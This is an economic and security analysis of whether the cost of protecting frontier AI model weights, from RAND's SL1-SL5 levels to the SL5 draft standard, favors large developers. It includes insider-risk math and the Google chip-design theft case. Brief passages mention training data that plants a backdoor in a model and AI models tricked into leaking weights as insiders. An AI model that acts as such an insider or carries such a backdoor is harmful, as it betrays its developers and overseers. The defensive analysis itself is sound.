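# Security Costs and Market Concentration in Frontier AI

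## What is being protected, and how a cost can keep competitors out

A frontier model is an AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models existing when its developer builds it. Very few companies train such models, and security researchers expect the intelligence services of rival states to try to steal them. Keeping a determined state out is expensive, so security is a question of competition as well as safety. Perhaps only the largest developers can afford it, or only those tied to hyperscalers, the few companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run cloud data centers on the largest scale. If so, the cost may shut out everyone else, and a law requiring such security might lock in the current leaders. One reply to this concern is that a developer that cannot protect a frontier model should not train one.

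### Model weights and the five security levels

A thief would most want a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Producing them takes chips, data and know-how, and a thief who copies them skips that work, as RAND, a US research organization, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Running the stolen model then takes only some computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The thief can also run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. A state could get a rival's best cyberattack or weapons-research tool this way for a small fraction of the cost of building one, and the owner cannot take the copy back. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time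 leaked irreversibly.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up, covers research methods, which are valuable secrets too. They are held in code, documents and people's heads, and someone can reveal some of them in a short conversation. Weights are easier to defend because they run to terabytes and most of the people who work with them never need to read the whole file.

RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including exploiting unpatched software, using a $180 USB cable that gives its owner remote control of a computer, offering bribes, planting job candidates, and carrying out armed break-ins. A strong defense against one does nothing about the others, so the defender has to pay for protection against all of them. Eight of the 38 are probably beyond criminals and insiders but within reach of states. A company that has only defended against criminals therefore has to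 buy new kinds of protection to stop states.

RAND arranged the defenses in five levels, each defined by the attacker it should stop. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
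| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through copy-resistant software, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, chips that shield the weights while in use, four layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, hardware and software from extremely reliable sources only, eight layers |

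For the top of the scale, RAND had in mind an attacker with something like 1,000 specialists working for years on one operation, a budget of up to $1 billion, and access that their state has built up over decades. SL5, or "state-proof" security for short, is the level at which a developer could plausibly claim to stop most such operations. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and thought developers would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. A draft standard now proposes requirements for SL5.

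The experts whom RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about how much protection the higher levels provide. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They argued most over measures that slow down research. Some insisted that a developer cannot secure its weights unless it cuts the number of people with access to the low tens; others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Part of the burden of high security is therefore slower work, which does not appear in a security budget. A rule requiring SL5 would impose that loss for a benefit the experts do not agree about.

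### What developers have promised

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, counts twelve companies that had published policies for managing severe AI risks by December 2025. Eleven of them covered the security of model weights. The current policies of Anthropic and OpenAI show the extent of these commitments.

Anthropic's main promise is to meet its own standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it first applied in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The controls it had planned are demanding for a commercial company. Under the plan, nobody keeps permanent high-level access to the weights, and an employee who needs access gets it temporarily and with another employee's approval. Fake weights serve as bait for intruders, and staff sweep the premises for listening devices.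 But that same May, according to the version history of its policy (Anthropic, 2026), the company removed sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from the threats the security standard covers. RAND's SL3 does include insider threats, so the two levels are not equivalent despite sharing a number. The exclusion also leaves out a route that a foreign intelligence service might well prefer.

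Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 2026, commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. It also recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could stand in for scarce weapons experts, or that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to those recommendations unilaterally, because a developer that paused to put strong protections in place while others continued would lose ground to the least careful developers. This argument also concerns cost and competition, but it runs counter to the worry about entrenchment, because voluntary security puts the developers that pay for it at a disadvantage.

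Besides its commitments, Anthropic publishes non-binding goals. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) wrote in May that it doubted isolated networks were a feasible path within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much such isolation would reduce productivity. It planned to run some models for users in isolated environments soon, but had left the matching physical security for later. This is real progress toward the top of RAND's scale, though the prototypes are still far from a company doing its everyday work in isolation.

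OpenAI's promises are harder to place on the scale because its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) names no RAND level. The framework lists encryption, approval by more than one person, detailed logging and limits on how fast anyone can draw data from unreleased models. It also cites ISO 27001 and SOC 2, security audits that many kinds of companies undergo. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI put a model in that class for the first time in September 2026, because of its hacking ability, as it announced in *Path to Astra*. Two weeks earlier, the company had said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

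Neither company has promised SL5, and Anthropic has firmly committed only to a level below the SL4 it recommends to everyone. As a result, there are no accounts from a frontier developer that has paid for state-proof security. Any estimate of how such security affects competition has to come from partial costings or from other industries.

### The budgets that security comes out of

In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train the strongest publicly available models. Google is also a hyperscaler. METR's longer list of companies with safety policies includes Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, as well as much smaller developers such as Magic and Cohere, for whom a large security bill would be a far heavier burden. Developers of open-weight models, who publish their weights for anyone to download, need to protect them only until release. After that, as RAND points out, guarding a particular copy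 has no value.

RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models date from 2023, so these figures are best read as a minimum for late 2026. Each also covers a single training run, while a year of computing includes experiments, abandoned runs and serving users. The $1 billion that RAND allows its strongest attacker is about five times the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra, so a state with enough chips and engineers would have done better to train its own model. An operation on that scale makes sense against a model that is much more expensive, or one that the state could not build at any price.

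Suppose one developer spends $1 billion a year on computing and another spends $10 billion. (These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any company.) If security costs each developer a fixed $200 million a year, that equals 20% of the smaller one's computing budget and 2% of the larger one's. The money might pay for designing a secure interface to the weights and keeping a team that can think like a foreign intelligence service. If security instead adds 5% to the cost of every chip, the smaller developer pays $50 million and the larger pays $500 million, so neither gains an advantage.

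A firm has economies of scale when its cost per unit falls as it grows, usually because it spreads fixed costs over more output. If a firm has fixed costs *F*, makes *q* units and spends *v* on each, its average cost is *F*/*q* + *v*, and only the first term shrinks as output grows. A firm has diseconomies of scale when its cost per unit rises as it grows. Security could cause these if a bigger company's staff and systems gave attackers openings faster than its output grew. RAND's benchmarks include both fixed and per-chip costs but give no prices, so the security levels alone do not show which developers they favor.

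### When a cost counts as a barrier

If the fixed part of security costs is large, whether it counts as a "barrier to entry" depends on how the term is defined, which economists have argued over since the 1950s.

Joe Bain, in *Barriers to New Competition* (1956), defined a barrier to entry as anything that lets established firms keep prices above their costs over the long run without drawing in new firms. Economies of scale qualify, as do customers' attachment to known brands and any other cost advantage that incumbents hold. George Stigler, in *The Organization of Industry* (1968), defined it more narrowly, as a cost that a newcomer has to bear and that firms already in the market do not. Under Stigler's definition, a cost that every firm pays is part of what the product costs rather than a barrier.

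Suppose a market has two developers, and each earns $900 million a year after all costs except security, counting a normal return to investors as a cost. Security costs each of them $500 million a year, which leaves $400 million of excess profit. A third developer, just as good, considers entering. Competition among three firms would lower prices, and each would earn $450 million a year before security costs. The newcomer would enter if security cost nothing, but after paying the same $500 million it would lose $50 million a year, so it stays out.

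The security cost is a barrier to entry under Bain's definition, because the incumbents earn $400 million each and no new firm enters to compete that away. Stigler's definition would not count it as a barrier, since a newcomer would pay the same cost as the incumbents. Stigler would attribute the outcome to a market too small to support three firms at that cost.

The dispute is partly about words, but Stigler's test helps distinguish unfair costs from merely high ones because it considers who pays and when. OpenAI trained GPT-4 before RAND had published its five levels, and no rule required it to meet anything like SL4. A company that had to reach SL4 before its first frontier training run would have to pay, before earning any revenue, for security that today's leaders did without as they grew. That difference is a barrier on either definition. So is a rule that exempts existing systems,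 or a parent company that provides its data-center security to one developer at a price others cannot get.

A cost can also benefit the firms that bear it. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed that a firm can gain from a measure that raises its own costs if it raises its rivals' costs more. Suppose a requirement adds 2 cents per dollar of output to a large firm's costs and 20 cents to those of its small competitors. If the small competitors' costs set the market price, the price may rise by nearly 20 cents, and the large firm keeps most of the difference. It does not need to drive anyone out of business or sell at a loss. The standard example is an American coal mining case that reached the Supreme Court in 1965, in which a small operator alleged that the big mechanized companies had agreed with the miners' union on high wages across the industry. The big companies paid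 those wages too, but they used less labor per ton. How well this applies to AI depends on which firms set prices there. If cheap open-weight models hold prices down, and their developers never pay to guard published weights, a security rule would raise the incumbents' costs without letting them charge more.

A related worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer the body that is supposed to regulate it. Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established firms often seek regulation because the state can keep competitors out by law. They tend to get their way because each firm gains a lot from a favorable rule, while the losses are spread across many people who hardly notice them. Capture could also plausibly happen here because regulators would rely on the industry's expertise. Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed for its security levels, 14 were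 senior staff at frontier AI companies and another four had worked at such organizations. This isn't evidence of bias in RAND's work, but a regulator drafting a binding standard would have to draw on much the same people. Companies might also use their influence to get a weak standard that they already meet. It is hard to infer incumbents' motives from their public positions. In its scaling policy, Anthropic favors outside governance of all relevant frontier developers, and in a footnote it asks regulators to try to spare smaller developers unnecessary compliance burdens. A company that sincerely wanted security and one that wanted fewer competitors could both endorse outside governance. The second company would have less reason to include the footnote, though it would be easy to write.

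This raises two questions, which can have different answers. Does the cost of protecting a frontier model favor large developers even if no law requires that protection? And would requiring it by law, including through proposals to bar anyone without it from training frontier models, give incumbents an advantage they would not otherwise have?

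## The SL5 draft standard: which costs of state-proof security are fixed

Whether state-proof security favors large developers depends on how much of its cost is fixed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft dated March 2026, lists in detail what a developer would have to buy. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that works with security staff from frontier AI companies, data center operators and government specialists. The Task Force wants developers to be able to adopt SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch on the protections within six months of deciding to, but it isn't asking anyone to adopt SL5 today.

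The SL5 draft standard covers only items with long lead times, such as buildings and chip features, because a company can't add those quickly. A complete standard would also include most of the controls that the US Defense Department requires of cloud systems holding secret data, so any cost estimate based on the draft is too low. The draft gives no cost figures, so sorting its requirements into fixed and scale-dependent costs means looking at how each one works.

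The draft assumes that the attacker is the $1 billion state operation RAND described, and that assumption alone makes security costs more fixed. A spy agency can commit the same people and money to stealing a model whether its developer has 200 employees or 10,000, so a small developer can't get by with a smaller defense.

Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company that is close to fully automating AI research. They argue that at that point a model's value comes increasingly from the research it does inside the company and less from sales to customers. Much of the design makes sense only if they are right.

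### The isolated network

A company following the draft would do its most sensitive work on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The network could span several buildings, including offices in a city far from the data center, as long as every site met the same standard and encrypted its links to the others. The network would contain "weight enclaves," smaller networks that hold the protected models and every machine that reads their weights. The company would train, fine-tune and run those models inside an enclave, and would also do its interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings, there.

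The enclave's main defense is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. It relies on the weights being far larger than anything researchers need to take out. Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabit per second. A thief who had beaten every other defense and used the whole connection would still need about 185 days to copy the file. The same connection could carry roughly 30,000 tokens of model output per second, which is plenty for a small research team. (These numbers are illustrative; the draft leaves the limit to each company.)

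Designing all this is mostly a fixed cost, since one design can serve 10,000 chips or a million. The limit on outgoing data costs little to install but becomes more of a burden as the company grows. The size of the model determines how much data can safely leave, so a company with ten times as many researchers has to divide the same amount among them. Opening a second enclave with a copy of the same model doesn't help much, because a thief could take half the model file from each. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send out less data, such as discarding the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or sending out only a plan for an experiment and having a weaker model carry it out.

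Bigger companies also spend more on links between sites, which a developer with a single site doesn't need. Each link needs at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

### Buildings, chips and suppliers

Every machine that can reach protected information must be in a space built to a version of the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold their most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, soundproofed enclosure, usually without windows. Metal shielding blocks radio signals that could reveal what the equipment is doing, and filters block similar signals in the power supply. Staff enter through two interlocking doors and may not bring wireless devices. Eavesdropping is a realistic concern for these companies. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security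 lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room.

Shielding costs depend mainly on floor area, but small sites pay somewhat more per square meter because they have more wall per unit of floor. A square room 20 meters wide and 5 meters high needs 3 square meters of shielding per square meter of floor, while a square hall 100 meters wide and 5 meters high needs 2.2. Inside the building, each rack of chips that handles a protected model needs its own shielded cabinet, which should let through no more than a ten-billionth of the signals' power. The cost of cabinets rises in proportion to the number of racks. It may be lower than the draft implies, since Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether cabinets need the full specification.

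The cost of guards is partly fixed. The rules that the draft borrows require someone to respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is lying open, or within 15 if it is locked away. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes about five people, however small the site. Beyond that, the number of guards grows with the site's area and number of entrances.

AI chips need their own defenses in case an attacker already controls the host computers they are attached to. The draft calls for chips that can lock the host out of their memory, encrypt what they send one another, run only approved code and resist physical tampering. Current products fall short of this. Memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depends on a secure area of the host's main processor, and commercial chipmakers in general don't design against physical attacks. Adding the missing features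 takes years, and a customer has to ask for them before the chipmaker finalizes the design.

Negotiating with a chipmaker takes about as much effort for an order of 10,000 chips as for a million, but the chipmaker has much more reason to listen to the larger customer. A small developer might therefore be unable to get these features at any price it could pay. This disadvantage may be temporary, because once a suitable chip is on the market, anyone can buy it at a slightly higher price that covers the design work. A company that enters the market in 2030 might pay a few percent extra for features the leaders spent years arranging. Thiergart and colleagues list whether such chips will be available in time as an open question.

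A developer can also avoid part of the problem by restricting its chips to a fixed set of programs that its engineers have proved can't leak data. It then doesn't have to wait for the chipmaker to solve that part, but it has to do more software work and repeat some of it whenever its methods change.

The draft calls for companies to test a sample of new chips before accepting a delivery, and the size of a useful sample hardly depends on the size of the order. Testing about 300 chips gives a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 1% of the order, whether the company bought 10,000 chips or a million. But sampling won't reliably catch tampering with a single chip. For critical components, the draft also requires physical inspection before first use and periodically afterward, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. The cost of these inspections grows with the amount of equipment.

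The cost of supplier controls is closer to fixed. A developer has to keep a list of its suppliers, assess them continuously and write security terms into contracts that also bind the suppliers' subcontractors. The number of suppliers depends more on how the company designs its systems than on how many units it buys. A big supplier may also refuse a small customer's terms. Some of the best options, including the encryption devices that the National Security Agency certifies for classified traffic, are open only to companies working with the government. This gives an incumbent with defense contracts an advantage that a newcomer can't easily buy.

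Finally, companies must hold outside data in a separate staging area while software checks it for hidden attacks, such as training examples that would plant a backdoor in the model. People then review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that today's detectors can't stop a sophisticated attacker, so they require companies to invest in research on better ones. That research costs the same however much data a company screens. Running the detectors costs more as the amount of data grows, but two developers training comparable models probably need comparable amounts, so this cost may also differ little among frontier companies.

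| Requirement | How the cost behaves | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Design of network and enclaves | Mostly fixed | Complexity of the system |
| Limit on outgoing data | Cheap to install, more restrictive for large teams | Model size and number of users |
| Encrypted links | Scale-dependent | Number of connected sites |
| Shielded buildings and racks | Mostly scale-dependent | Floor area and number of racks |
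| Guards | Mixture | Minimum crew per site, then area and entrances |
| Chip security features | Fixed at first, later scale-dependent | Negotiation, then price per chip |
| Hardware testing and inspection | Mixture | Sample size, then amount of critical equipment |
| Supplier controls | Mostly fixed | Number of suppliers |
| Screening of outside data | Mixture | Detection research, then volume of data |

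The draft's rules for vetting staff would add another cost, which grows mainly with headcount.

Prices are much harder to determine. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report on model weights, estimates that full-scale, government-owned SL5 data centers would require "tens of billions" of dollars. The essay doesn't separate the extra cost of security from the chips, power and buildings that any large data center needs, and it gives no prices for individual items. Security would cost $3 billion if it made up a tenth of a $30 billion project and $10 billion if it made up a third, and the essay doesn't indicate which share is more realistic.

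### Security as a share of the computing bill

Without real prices, it is still possible to work out how large the fixed part would have to be for security to put small developers at a serious disadvantage. Let *K* be a developer's yearly spending on computing, *F* the fixed cost of security per year, and *c* the security spending that each dollar of computing requires. Total security spending is *F* + *cK*, so as a share of computing it is

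*F*/*K* + *c*.

As with average cost, only the first term shrinks with size. To include one-time work in *F*, the company spreads its cost over the years the work will be useful. For example, $1.5 billion of design and engineering spread over five years, plus $200 million a year for permanent teams, gives an *F* of $500 million a year.

If the fixed cost is $500 million a year and *c* is 4%, a developer that spends $20 billion a year on computing pays 6.5% of that amount for security, with 2.5% for the fixed part and 4% for the rest. A developer that spends $1 billion pays 54%, because the fixed part rises to 50%. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real company. The table shows how the shares change with the fixed cost, keeping *c* at 4%.

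| Fixed cost per year | *K* = $1 billion | *K* = $5 billion | *K* = $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 9% | 5% | 4.25% |
| $500 million | 54% | 14% | 6.5% |
| $2 billion | 204% | 44% | 14% |

If SL5's fixed costs are $10 million a year, the gap between the smallest and largest developers' rates is less than one percentage point. At $50 million, the smallest pays twice the rate of the largest, but 9% is unlikely to keep it out of the market. At $2 billion, it would spend twice as much on security as on computing. The worry about concentration is therefore reasonable if fixed costs run to hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but weak if they run to tens of millions. The higher range looks more likely, at least for the first companies to implement SL5, because the draft calls for so many separate engineering programs.

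The ranking can also reverse if a large developer is harder to protect and so has a higher *c*. With a fixed cost of $500 million, its *c* would have to be 47.5 percentage points above the small developer's for the two to pay the same share, which is hard to imagine. With a fixed cost of $50 million, a difference of 4.75 points would be enough. A large company with work spread over many sites and thousands of people who need access might well have a *c* of 9% where a small one has 4%.

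Per-chip security costs raise the budget a developer needs to enter the market, even when every developer pays the same rate. Suppose investors will back a developer only if security takes no more than 10% of its computing budget. The smallest annual budget that qualifies is *F*/(10% − *c*). With a fixed cost *F* of $500 million and per-chip costs *c* of 4% of the budget, that is about $8.3 billion. If *c* rises to 7%, the minimum doubles to about $16.7 billion, because only 3% of the budget is left to cover the fixed cost instead of 6%.

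The formula also assumes that all of a developer's computing needs SL5, whereas the draft allows less capable models to run outside the enclaves. A large company that kept a quarter of its computing inside the enclaves would spend about 1% of its total budget on the security costs that depend on scale, which would lower its overall security share to 3.5%. A newcomer with one frontier model and no other products might have to protect nearly everything it runs.

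### Does security add much to the cost of computing?

One objection is that the cost of computing already keeps almost everyone out. This seems right for a newcomer that copies the leaders' approach. If it can raise $20 billion a year for chips and power, it can probably raise the extra $1.3 billion for security, and an ordinary rise in chip prices could matter more to it than SL5. The company facing a 54% surcharge has a computing budget of only $1 billion and may have had no chance of reaching the frontier anyway.

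It works less well for a newcomer that finds a cheaper method. Suppose better algorithms let a small team match the leaders on a computing budget of $2 billion. In the example above, its security would still cost $580 million, or 29% of that budget. The team would need less computing, but it would still have to negotiate with chipmakers, design an isolated network and check its suppliers. Security costs therefore weigh most heavily on the competitors most likely to challenge companies whose main advantage is money. Under any rule that applied above a set level of capability, security's share of the budget would also grow over time, because the computing needed to reach that level tends to fall.

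Investors also have to consider how much they could recover if the newcomer failed. Chips can be resold, and a company that rents them can stop paying, but a custom security architecture is worth little to anyone else, so it is largely a sunk cost. Suppose the small team buys its $2 billion of chips outright, fails, and sells them for 60% of the price. It loses $800 million on the chips and, if nobody wants the security work, the full $580 million it spent on that. Security then makes up 42% of the loss, compared with 22% of the spending. That could deter investors who might otherwise have backed a risky venture.

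### Slower research

The draft standard may burden labs more by slowing research than by raising their spending. Under the draft, nobody can write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave. A researcher studying a model's internal workings usually types a command, looks at the result and tries something else a minute later. In an enclave, each piece of code would need testing and a cryptographic signature before it could run. If that took two hours each time, someone who used to try twenty small changes in a day would manage three or four.

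To limit delays to research, Thiergart and colleagues would let AI models write and run experiments on the isolated network outside the enclaves without full human review, as long as the experiments stay in confined environments. Work that doesn't touch the protected weights could therefore continue at close to its usual pace. The delays would affect fine-tuning, interpretability and fixing problems in large training runs.

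The draft also makes it hard to train a model across several sites. Each enclave has to fit inside a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange far more data than the limit on outgoing traffic would allow, so a company with several sites would have to move the data on encrypted drives. The draft speculates that separate sites could do reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and exchange updates once a day by carrying the drives between them. If long-distance links can't be made safe against a state, training across sites may not be feasible at all. This would hurt companies whose largest training runs no longer fit on one site, but not a newcomer with a single data center.

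Security measures that affect staff are no easier. In *Security*, a talk given before the draft existed, Thiergart (2025) warned that dividing information as strictly as US intelligence programs do would reduce productivity too much. Thiergart added that government clearances were too slow for the industry and that top engineers would refuse to move to data centers in the desert. The draft addresses the last problem by allowing secure offices in cities.

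The draft standard does not estimate how much slower research would be overall. Anthropic built prototype isolated environments partly to measure lost productivity, and these may eventually provide an estimate. Some of the loss will be proportional to a developer's size. An extra day of idle chips costs a developer with a $20 billion computing budget about $55 million and one with a $1 billion budget about $2.7 million, the same share of each budget. Delays of this kind belong in *c* in the formula.

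Whether delay hurts a leader or an entrant more depends on when it begins and who else bears it. Suppose a leader is six months ahead of its closest rival, and security slows research by 20%. If only the leader adopts it, the leader completes 9.6 months' worth of work in a year while its rival completes 12, and the lead disappears in two and a half years. If both have to adopt it on the same date, the rival still has six months' worth of work to catch up on, which now takes it seven and a half months. If each has to adopt it only on reaching a certain capability, the leader slows down first and the rival follows six months later, so the gap stays at six months. A rule tied to capability is the fairest of these to the rival, at least in research speed.

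Delay before the work starts hurts an entrant more than an incumbent. A company can't add SL5 facilities to an existing site at short notice, so an entrant would have to begin building before it had a frontier model to show investors. An entrant that has raised $2.4 billion and spends $100 million a month uses up a quarter of its money in a six-month delay, while an incumbent can pay for those months out of revenue.

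The entrant would also have trouble earning revenue afterward. The public can't reach any part of the isolated network, so a company couldn't sell access to a protected model over the internet as it does now. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart wondered whether a developer could keep running models for users at SL5 at all. Incumbents could support themselves by selling access to older, less capable models while using their best one for internal research, but a newcomer whose only competitive model was inside an enclave would have nothing to sell. This could well be a bigger obstacle than the cost of security.

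### Why no company is likely to adopt SL5 alone

The leaders also have reason not to adopt SL5 first, since they would fall behind rivals that didn't follow, as Anthropic argued about SL4. A company might be willing to adopt it if the others did too, but it has no good way to check whether they have. Companies keep the details of their security secret, partly for sound reasons, and even an honest one would struggle to prove what level it had reached. Each therefore has reason to suspect that the others are skimping on security, and to delay adopting SL5 itself.

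Nevo makes the same point about competition and adds that a developer bears only a fraction of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Theft also leaves the owner with a working copy that it can keep selling. Suppose SL5 costs a developer $1.3 billion a year, as in the example, and reduces the developer's expected losses from theft by $800 million and everyone else's by $5 billion. Society would gain a great deal from the protection, but the company would lose $500 million a year, before counting slower research.

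A company might still go first. One that is far ahead has more to lose if a state steals its model and hands it to a competitor, and a reputation for strong security could win government contracts. So far these incentives haven't been enough. In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relayed the report along with Anthropic's objection that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic had written in August that its protections did not cover state attackers using novel methods, and that no frontier developer had good enough security for its most capable models.

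Commercial pressure seems to affect much less demanding precautions as well. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two employees warned executives about weak security around tests of the company's models, and the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly to keep the models' release on schedule. Those warnings weren't about theft by states, but a company that won't delay a release for safer testing is unlikely to accept SL5's delays on its own.

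The Task Force proposes preparing for SL5 without yet committing to it. Nevo also favors this and argues that developing the tools for SL5 doesn't in itself slow AI progress. A company could design the network, work with chipmakers and construct suitable buildings now, then put off the restrictions on daily work until the danger justified them. This removes much of the competitive penalty, but it means paying most of the fixed costs early, perhaps years before they bring any benefit, and a large developer can afford that far more easily than a small one. Even with this approach available, the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, judges on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that on the current path the industry probably won't reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research.

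SL5's fixed costs keep nobody out of the market as long as nobody adopts it. They would start to if the leading companies agreed to adopt it together, or if a government required it. Thiergart thinks SL5, unlike the lower levels, will need coordination across the industry and government. The details of that coordination would affect competition. The draft thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and former security chiefs from Google, among others. The provisional list names nobody from a smaller developer of frontier models, who might have asked for a version suited to a company with one building and a margin for error of a few hundred chips.

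Thiergart also suggested rewarding companies that reach SL4 or SL5, such as with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations. Rewards would not force anyone out, but they could still favor the largest developers. An electricity discount is worth most to the companies that use the most electricity, and only companies that can pay the fixed costs would qualify. A grant toward those fixed costs would do more for a small developer, because $100 million equals 10% of a $1 billion computing budget and 0.5% of a $20 billion one.

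## Large laboratories as targets: more staff, more systems, more ways in

Fixed costs favor large developers, but that advantage could shrink or disappear if large developers are harder to protect. They have more employees who could steal something, more software, buildings and customers, and usually more that is worth stealing.

### Counting the people who could turn

The effect of size is easiest to calculate for staff. A company's insider pool is everyone whose legitimate access would let them steal a protected asset or help a thief. Suppose the pool has *n* people, and each has a probability *p* of turning in a given year, whether for money, out of resentment or under pressure from a foreign state. Each person stays honest with probability 1 − *p*. If their decisions are independent, all of them stay honest with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one turns is

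1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 0.1%, this comes to 9.5% for 100 people and 63% for 1,000. No one knows the true value of *p*, and the result depends heavily on it.

| People with access | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |

Insiders who decide to steal can still be stopped. A company with 1,000 insiders could be about as safe as one with 100 if its monitoring stopped nine out of ten of the thieves who would have succeeded at the smaller company, but that is a demanding standard.

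The formula also assumes that each person's decision to steal is independent of everyone else's, which is often unrealistic. Layoffs or a scandal can make many people consider theft in the same year. Suppose nobody turns to theft in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth each person has a 1% chance of doing so. The average is still 0.1% a year, but the yearly chance of at least one thief is now 10% for 1,000 people and 6.3% for 100, so most of the larger company's disadvantage disappears. Its bad years are much worse, though, because about ten of the 1,000 people would turn to theft at once, and two thieves working together can defeat a rule that requires a second person to approve access.

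Intelligence services also choose whom to approach, and a larger staff gives them more chances to find someone in debt or with relatives they can threaten.

Thiergart argues that developers need to treat their own AI models as a new kind of insider. Copies of one model are hardly independent, since an input that tricks one copy into leaking data would probably work on the others. A startup with 50 employees and thousands of AI agents may therefore have a bigger insider problem than you would expect from its headcount.

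### Letting fewer people near the weights

Large laboratories can reduce this risk by limiting access. If only 50 people can reach the weights, at a yearly risk of 0.1% per person, the total yearly risk is 4.9% whether the company employs 200 people or 20,000. A startup that gives all 60 of its employees access has a yearly risk of 5.8%, slightly more than a large laboratory that enforces the 50-person limit.

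The 50 have to include everyone who could get in, such as administrators who can grant themselves access and technicians who service the machines. The risk also accumulates, reaching 22% over five years. A spy agency that knows about the compartment will concentrate on the people inside it. If that raises *p* fivefold, to 0.5%, the risk is 22% every year, which is serious but about a third of the 63% for a company that lets 1,000 people in.

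Compartmentalizing access offers little protection against the people who manage it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sentenced to 87 Months for Selling Stolen Trade Secrets to Russian Broker* describes Peter Williams, a former general manager at an American defense contractor who used that position to sell components of hacking tools. Williams didn't work for an AI developer, but AI developers also have senior managers with broad access.

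Small companies may find it harder to compartmentalize access. In a team of 20, the engineer who trains the model may also maintain the servers and review the access logs, so the company can't separate those roles. A large developer starts with more people with access, but it has enough specialists to divide the work and reduce that number.

### How Linwei Ding copied Google's chip designs

The best-documented insider theft at a frontier developer took place at Google, which had already restricted access in this way. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software for the chips in its AI data centers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) says that only employees whose jobs required the files could open them. Ding was one of those employees, so he didn't have to break into anything. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024)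 reports that Google called him a junior employee.

The files covered the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems built on chips from other companies, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. None of the trade secrets in the indictment were model weights. Starting in May 2022, Ding copied material into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed the author names and folder locations that the monitoring software relied on, according to The Wire China. Ding uploaded more than 14,000 pages, and prosecutors argued that 2,425 of them contained trade secrets.

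Google nearly caught Ding in early December 2023, when it noticed that he had uploaded 66 files. Some contained information about employees, and Google suspected that he wanted to poach colleagues for a new company. An investigator called Ding, who was in China. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. About three weeks later, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had pitched his own AI startup to investors in Beijing. Google then searched his activity history and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after they began.

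According to the indictment, Google compared the location of employees' laptops with their badge scans, and a mismatch was supposed to raise an alert. While Ding was in China, he had an intern scan his badge. The safeguard should have caught him sooner, but according to The Wire China, Google didn't flag the discrepancy.

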